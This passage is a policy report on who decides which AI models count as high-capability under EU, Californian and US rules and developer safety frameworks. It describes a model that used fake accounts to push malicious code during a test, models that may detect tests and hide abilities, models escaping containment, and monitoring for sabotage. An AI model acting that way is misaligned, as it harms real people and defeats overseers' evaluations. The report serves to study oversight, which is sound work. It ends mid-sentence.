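# Who should decide which AI models count as high-capability and so trigger stricter obligations

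## What does it mean to classify an AI model as high-capability?

Capability classification sorts artificial intelligence (AI) models into tiers by what they can do, or what a rule presumes they can do, and places stricter obligations on the higher tiers. A high-capability tier is any tier that carries these extra obligations. Governments began classifying models this way in 2023 and 2024, first through a US executive order and then through the European Union (EU) AI Act (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). As of late 2026, the EU, the US federal government, the state of California and leading AI developers all do so, but they use different cutoffs and give different people the job of setting them.

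### What follows from a high tier

Most of the obligations concern testing, security, reporting or release. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties for the upper tier, models "with systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

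California relies more on public disclosure. Senate Bill 53 (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the legal database AGORA) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. Any developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

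Neither law makes a developer wait for permission to release a model, but a high tier can still cause delays. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Companies also slow their own work, and may do so before they have classified a model. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met its Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

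### Five powers in one decision

Deciding which AI models count as high-capability involves five separate powers. The first is to write the criteria, for instance by choosing the test score a model must reach to qualify. The second is to produce the evidence, by running the tests or adding up the computing power. The third is to apply the criteria to a particular model, and the fourth is to hear the appeal if the developer disputes the result. The fifth is to set the obligations, which determines how much depends on the other four.

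In the EU, several bodies share these powers. The legislators set a threshold based on computing power in the AI Act, along with the obligations for models above it. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can change the threshold, which it currently describes as under review. Most of the evidence comes from the provider, who estimates the computing power and supplies benchmark scores, though a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model it should examine more closely. The Commission decides contested cases and hears the first request to reconsider its own decisions. The EU's Court of Justice is the final authority on what the Act means.

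California's legislature used computing power and company revenue to set the law's scope, but left large developers to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each large developer also assesses its own models against its thresholds and describes how it will respond. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review the legal definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

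Executive Order 14409 concentrates more power in one place. Several federal bodies develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines what counts as a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. The order provides no appeal and disclaims any intention to create rights that a company could enforce in court. The administration had not published the resulting framework by mid-October 2026, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, so the public did not know which models it covers. This secrecy itself shifts power to the government, because a developer that has not seen the criteria cannot apply them to its own model and has to ask the government.

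OpenAI holds nearly all five powers under its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework (a developer's published policy that defines capability tiers and the safeguards for each). Outsiders do some of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a research organisation. Contributing this evidence does not give either organisation a vote on the tier.

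There are several established ways to apply criteria to a model. In self-classification, the developer applies the criteria to its own model and acts on the result, as OpenAI did with Astra. In designation, a public authority decides that a particular model belongs in the high-capability tier. (OpenAI wrote that it was "designating" Astra as Critical, but this report calls that self-classification because the company was deciding about its own model.) Presumption and rebuttal combines the two. A model that meets a simple test counts as being in the tier unless its developer proves otherwise.

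The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold belongs in the stricter tier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that disputes this bears the burden of proof, and its obligations continue while the Commission considers its case. The provider cannot leave the tier by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Classification therefore depends on what the model is capable of, however well its developer has contained it.

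### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that puts a model in a tier. Existing schemes use four kinds of trigger: training compute, tested capability, number of users and the size of the developer. These triggers leave very different amounts of judgement to whoever applies them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb, which the Commission also gives for large language models, needs only two numbers:

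training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words or other data it learns from. The factor of six arises because passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more.

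Take a model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens, and suppose that it is "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the EU presumes that this model belongs in its upper tier. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so the same model is not a frontier model there. Its developer would have reached the EU's threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, and would need about 42 trillion to reach California's. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take about twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two thresholds.

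Two people who do this sum for the same model should get nearly the same answer if they agree on what to count. The Commission accepts any method of estimation that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not change either result in the example, but it could matter for a model just below a threshold. The Commission expects providers to count the compute used to produce private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but lets them leave out failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that the new one learned to imitate. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, the initial large training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after the initial run, and both the EU and California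 count it.

Classifying models by tested capability leaves the most to judgement. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in some domain, such as biology or cyberattack. In explaining its Critical threshold, OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on "many well-protected systems" with no human directing it step by step. Someone has to choose the tools, decide how many systems count as "many" and which are well protected, and decide how hard testers must try before a failed attack counts as evidence that the model cannot do it. The EU's legal test is vaguer still. Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, a model is in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard changes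 whenever the leading models improve.

Reach among users also matters, because even a moderately capable model can do widespread damage when it fails if thousands of firms depend on it. Annex XIII of the AI Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes reach one of the criteria for designation and presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Counting registered users takes little judgement, although nobody can do it before release. Interpreting the count takes more judgement, because the 10,000 figure establishes only one of seven criteria that the Commission has to take into account, and the annex gives no figure for ordinary end-users.

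The size of the developer is the easiest trigger to check. In California, a developer of frontier models counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, which an accountant can establish from the books. Size is a fact about the company rather than the model, and some proposals would regulate developers on that basis instead of classifying their models. California uses revenue alongside compute, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information and report incidents, but does not have to write a framework or summarise its risk assessments.

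Training compute is easy to measure, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds based on it "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Capability is an imperfect guide to risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats training compute as a less direct one. Heim and Koessler accept this and would use compute only as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, so a regulator can use it to choose which models to examine. Capability evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs. The proposal is sensible, but someone still has to make the difficult judgement at the second stage.

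### The two errors

Any threshold will sometimes leave out a dangerous model or catch a harmless one, and compute thresholds do both. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a dangerous model can fall below a threshold that would once have caught it. A model that learned by imitating a larger one can also fall below it, since the EU does not count the compute used to train the larger model. California's legislators acknowledged in their law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. As an example of a harmless model that a threshold would catch, the Commission describes one that can only transcribe speech but took 10^24 FLOP to train. That is ten times the compute in the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model, so it has to make an exception to exclude the model.

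Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold may include too many models and a high one too few. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs better evidence or a trigger more closely related to the danger.

Who decides matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose that testing leaves a probability *p* that a model is dangerous. Let *M* be how bad the decider considers it to leave a dangerous model out of the high tier, and *F* how bad they consider it to include a harmless one. A decider who wants to minimise expected harm will choose the high tier when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). A decider who considers a missed danger twice as bad as a false alarm needs a probability above one third, while one who considers it nine times as bad needs a probability above one tenth. If the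 tests leave a 20 per cent chance of danger, the first will leave the model out of the high tier and the second will include it, even if both read the results honestly.

A false alarm directly burdens a developer with delay, extra testing and lost sales, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. The developer therefore has a reason to leave models out of the high-capability category. A public official faces blame for a disaster but does not bear the losses from a late product, and so has a reason to include too many. Neither tendency always holds. OpenAI slowed Astra over a danger that was only possible. An official instructed to promote the industry may also lean towards leniency. Executive Order 14409, for example, opens by praising the administration's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

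The type of trigger limits how much such leanings can affect the result. Under a compute threshold, a lenient official and a cautious developer would classify the model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP the same way, because the discretion belonged to whoever set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. A capability test requires a new judgment for each model. The burden of proof then settles some cases that would otherwise depend on who decides. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution when it used the phrase "cannot rule out". The EU's presumption has a similar effect on models above its threshold, since a provider that wants to leave the tier must offer arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

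## How do AI developers classify their own models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, and all three use a similar process. The company defines capability thresholds and its staff test models against them. Executives or an internal committee then decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are strong enough. Outsiders often run tests or comment on the evidence, but none of the frameworks lets them change a model's classification.

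### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets four thresholds for the company's Claude models. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting any of the few hundred specialists worldwide who could otherwise do the job. The third threshold covers models with enough access to sensitive systems, and enough capacity for deception, that they could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

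Anthropic concedes that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its models meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. They also meet it if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to, and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. The policy gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times as much algorithmic efficiency. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

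normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth

To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without help from AI, which it cannot do by evaluating a single model.

The policy does not commit Anthropic to particular tests. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts assemble the evidence, describe the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. Anthropic needs their approval only if its decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

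Anthropic's safeguards depend on which threshold a model crosses. Above the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic maintains its ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level") protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model. Above the higher weapons threshold, it applies protections that are at least as strong to more kinds of use. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

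Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model above the research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether each condition holds. The trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy does not require Anthropic to change a rating in response.

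### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a model with Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

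Staff begin with automated tests, which they can easily repeat on successive versions of a model. They can follow these with "deep dives", such as attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends a rating and safeguards. The group may ask outside experts for evidence or opinions, but it does not have to follow their advice. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

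A High rating requires safeguards before release. A Critical rating requires them during development too, because a model that dangerous could do harm if someone stole it or it misbehaved inside the company. The 2025 text called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified what would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI therefore writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. A commentary on the forum GreaterWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally omit how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

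In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the law in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. They cover misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), automated AI research, and models that pursue their own goals. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains.

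Staff run early-warning evaluations, which are meant to detect a dangerous capability before a model fully has it. According to Google DeepMind (2025), they combine the results with a wider analysis of the model and explicitly decide whether the risk is acceptable. If a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. These safeguards include security against theft and restrictions on what users can do with the model. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that the company cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body approves the safety case.

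Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate", and the company decides when to do so unless the law requires it. An analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new capability levels but calls the governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability.

### When the tests cannot settle the question

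Companies have sometimes chosen the higher tier because they could not rule a capability out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. In one trial described in the model's system card, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. But it could not rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it activated ASL-3 protections.

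Two months later OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it described the rating as precautionary. It added monitors for dangerous biological content, trained the model to refuse such requests and acted against accounts that kept making them. Both companies released their products on the day they announced the ratings, so in these cases the higher tier brought more safeguards but did not keep the products off the market.

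Developers do not always choose the higher rating when they are unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In 2025 Anthropic's policy had put the burden of proof on the lower rating, but here the company went with its best judgement.

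A company can also accept an obligation without settling whether its model's rating requires it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold it used at the time, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline case, since the analysis is useful whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

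In November Anthropic gave two different answers in two days on whether it had met the research threshold, which it had since redefined. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that the model had met the threshold. On 10 November the company told investors in a securities filing that "we have met this threshold", citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was less forgiving, and headed a discussion of the system card's treatment of the subject "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Compulsory outside review depends on whether Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold,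 so a finding about the company as a whole leaves it unclear whether the review is required.

### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI was also unsure at first how to rate GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. On 7 August, it warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical. It had rated earlier models High. A model can reach Critical by breaking into well-protected systems unaided, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

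Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the firm Critical rating that followed in September required stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints (the copies saved during training) and monitoring of how it used tools. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, and OpenAI (2026) described in the system card how it monitored the full course of the model's work. OpenAI at first limited customer access to the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers, and planned to extend it to more people working on defence. It also trained the model to resist manipulation. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

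OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The framework's top tier had changed the product and slowed the company's work, but not for long. OpenAI has since rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical too.

Outside evidence on the rating was mixed. The security company Irregular tested Astra before release. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model an average success rate of 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85 per cent. Astra was hardly better at evading detection, at 52 per cent compared with 51. Irregular did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. Under a strict reading of the Critical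 definition, that last finding could have supported a High rating, so OpenAI appears to have chosen the more cautious option.

### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practising attacks. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on Yellow.com, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the institute's simulations. It completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each succeeded in three. The new version also broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the gap between six and three could be partly luck, but no earlier model had passed the industrial test.

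A claim that a model is safe enough is harder to check. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act against their makers' intentions) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

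METR described its review as "relatively lightweight". It worked only from the internal version of the report, so it could assess Anthropic's argument but not independently verify the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR got much more access for its work on automated research, but could publish less of what it saw. It was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although that is an improvement on having to trust Anthropic's.

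METR has disagreed with Anthropic more than once. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That finding came almost four months after the date it concerned, so it could inform the next rating but came too late to affect how Anthropic handled the models in the summer.

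### Models that suspect a test

All these judgements become less reliable if a model can tell when someone is testing it. It might hide a dangerous ability, or behave better than in ordinary use. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

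A dispute over another test by the UK institute shows how hard this is to resolve. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and the institute examined them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. The improved behaviour is consistent with both explanations, even though they have opposite implications for safety.

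The problem affects low ratings more than high ones. A model that breaks into a hardened network has shown that it can do so, whatever it believed about its situation. A model that fails may be unable or unwilling. Suppose that evaluators initially see a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model never fails the safety test. If the test would expose a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, a clean result cuts the chance of danger to about 4 per cent:

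(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If some dangerous models would recognise the test and hide the ability, so that it exposes only 50 per cent of them, the same clean result leaves a chance of about 18 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

Someone who considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm would choose the lower tier in the first case and the higher tier in the second. The institute and METR face the same difficulty as the developer, so giving an outsider the decision would not remove it. A rule to put uncertain cases in the higher tier would help, whoever applied it.

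### Should developers have the last word?

The best argument for self-classification is that developers can usually see much more of a model than outsiders can. A developer can study the model throughout training, see how employees use it and compare it with unreleased versions. For its outside check of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model.

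Developers also have the expertise to get the best performance from their models, and they can act quickly. OpenAI reached its provisional view on Astra within days of the test results and published it the next day. By contrast, METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September. Anthropic published them in its system card on 9 November, after having the chance to review and edit the text.

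A company can, however, grant access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The objection is strong, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR after an unwelcome finding. This is a reason to give evaluators a legal right of access, not a reason to let the developer keep the decision about how its models are classified.

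The argument that developers should classify their own models because of their expertise is weaker than it was, since the UK institute now runs attack simulations hard enough to challenge leading models. Knowing what a model can do also does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear, and developers have commercial reasons to weigh that risk differently from the public.

Speed is a good reason to let developers put a model in a higher tier without waiting for permission, but a poor reason to let them decide alone that a model belongs in a lower one. A mistake there leaves the public exposed, and no one else is required to check for it. Anthropic does not defend self-classification as a permanent arrangement. Its policy recommends that third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

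## How does the European Union decide which models pose systemic risk?

In the EU, as under the companies' own frameworks, the developer is usually the first to judge whether its model belongs in the upper tier. But Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act require the developer to report the result and allow the European Commission to overrule it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends largely on what a system is used for. The amendments did not change Articles 51 and 52, so their text in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026 is the same as when the Act was passed.

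### From training run to published list

The AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high impact capabilities.

*Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition or learning that it will. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier would pass 10^25 FLOP a little over a quarter of the way through its training. But its developer could calculate this before training began, and the two weeks would run from then, so the Commission could learn of the model before it is fully trained.

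A model below the compute threshold can also trigger the duty to notify. It meets the first condition if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it matches the most advanced models. But the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51 names no tool, benchmark or score, so the provider of such a model has little guidance on whether to report it.

A provider that accepts the compute figure can still send arguments with its notification, but it has to show that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Safeguards do not count, so one plausible candidate is a model that is well behind the leaders because its large training run went badly. As the leaders improve, more models above the fixed threshold will fall behind them, and their providers will have a better case. This is part of the background to the dispute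 over raising the threshold.

The model remains in the systemic-risk tier unless the provider's arguments persuade the Commission to exclude it. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the provider must meet the tier's obligations while it waits.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, after an alert from its scientific panel, or when it discovers a model that the provider should have reported. It has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which appear in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

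- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users.

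The annex does not say how much each criterion counts. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an "overall assessment", and the European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This discretion would let the Commission designate a small model that learned a dangerous skill by imitating a larger one. It also means a provider cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

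The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 does not offer this option to a provider whose arguments against the compute presumption have failed.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article does not require it to publish notifications or the arguments it has accepted or rejected.

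| Power | Who holds it in the EU |
|---|---|
| Write the criteria | Parliament and the Council of member states wrote them. The Commission can amend the compute threshold, add benchmarks and update Annex XIII. |
| Produce the evidence | Mainly the provider. The Commission can ask for information and for access to a model. |
| Apply the criteria | The provider, when it decides whether to notify. The Commission rules on rebuttals and designates models. |
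| Hear the appeal | The Commission reassesses its own designations. The EU courts can review its decisions. |
| Set the obligations | Parliament and the Council. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, fills in the detail. |

The Commission has a role in the first four powers, and in reassessments it reviews its own decisions. Its main weakness is limited access to evidence, because only the provider knows from the start how much compute went into a model.

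### The scientific panel

The scientific panel is meant to give the Commission expertise from outside the companies. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, on how to classify and evaluate them.

The panel has 60 seats. The Commission chooses the members for two-year terms, which it can renew. They sit as individuals and do not represent an employer or a government. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) required at least four-fifths of members to be European nationals, which leaves at most 12 seats for others. The Commission may also appoint a chair and vice-chair recommended by a majority of the panel.

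According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, panel members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and the public can see their declarations of interest. The ban on these ties does not by itself exclude someone who left a developer shortly before joining.

The panel's formal power is to issue a "qualified alert", which can prompt the Commission to designate a model. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), as reproduced by Springlex, requires support from a majority of all panel members, not just those attending a meeting. That is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The panel must give its reasons and send the alert through a secure channel. The regulation's preamble, on EUR-Lex, gives the possible consequences for the provider as the reason for requiring a majority.

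This is a high bar for a warning that the Commission is free not to act on. An expert who finds something alarming must persuade 30 colleagues before the alert has any formal standing. A lower bar would let the Commission consider warnings it would otherwise never receive, and it could dismiss the additional false alarms.

The panel was also appointed late, on 1 June 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, ten months after the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply. It held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, and met in person for the first time on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members spent that November afternoon scoping their first projects, on subjects including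 evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, and mentions no qualified alert. Between the two meetings, members contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment.

### Scoring models by capability

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts to suggest the technical tools that Article 51 does not name. The experts' studies do not represent the Commission's position.

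The most detailed proposal comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They would combine a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compare that score with a reference model's. Their worked example uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH, and HumanEval (programming tasks). For real use, they would add tests of models working as agents.

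The weights come from principal components analysis, a standard way of summarising many measurements with a few. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst puts the columns on a common scale, by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its spread. The first principal component is then the weighted sum of columns along which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. In their table of 33 models, it accounted for 69 per cent of the variation. With each result written as a fraction, the formula is:

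score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, purely as an illustration. It got 73.5, 43.9, 47.6 and 90.2 per cent on the four tests:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The unrounded weights give a threshold of 0.99, and any model that scores at least that would count as having high-impact capabilities. To save money, providers would run the tests in stages. In the example, a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro is ruled out without further testing.

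The choice of reference model affects the classification far more than the mathematics does. Once the columns are on a common scale, the four benchmarks count almost equally, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a simple average would lose very little. But nine of the 33 models are in the tier when GPT-4o is the reference, and only two are when it is o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model in the same table. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the enforcement authority, as a matter of law, policy and risk. The formula would therefore make classification more predictable for providers, but someone at the Commission would still have to decide how many of them to regulate.

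Small errors could also decide borderline cases. Mistral Large scored 0.94 in the example, just under GPT-4o's 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by adding random errors to the benchmark results, and found that the ranking of models barely changed. However, the smallest errors they tried, typically 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark, would shift a model's score by about 0.13:

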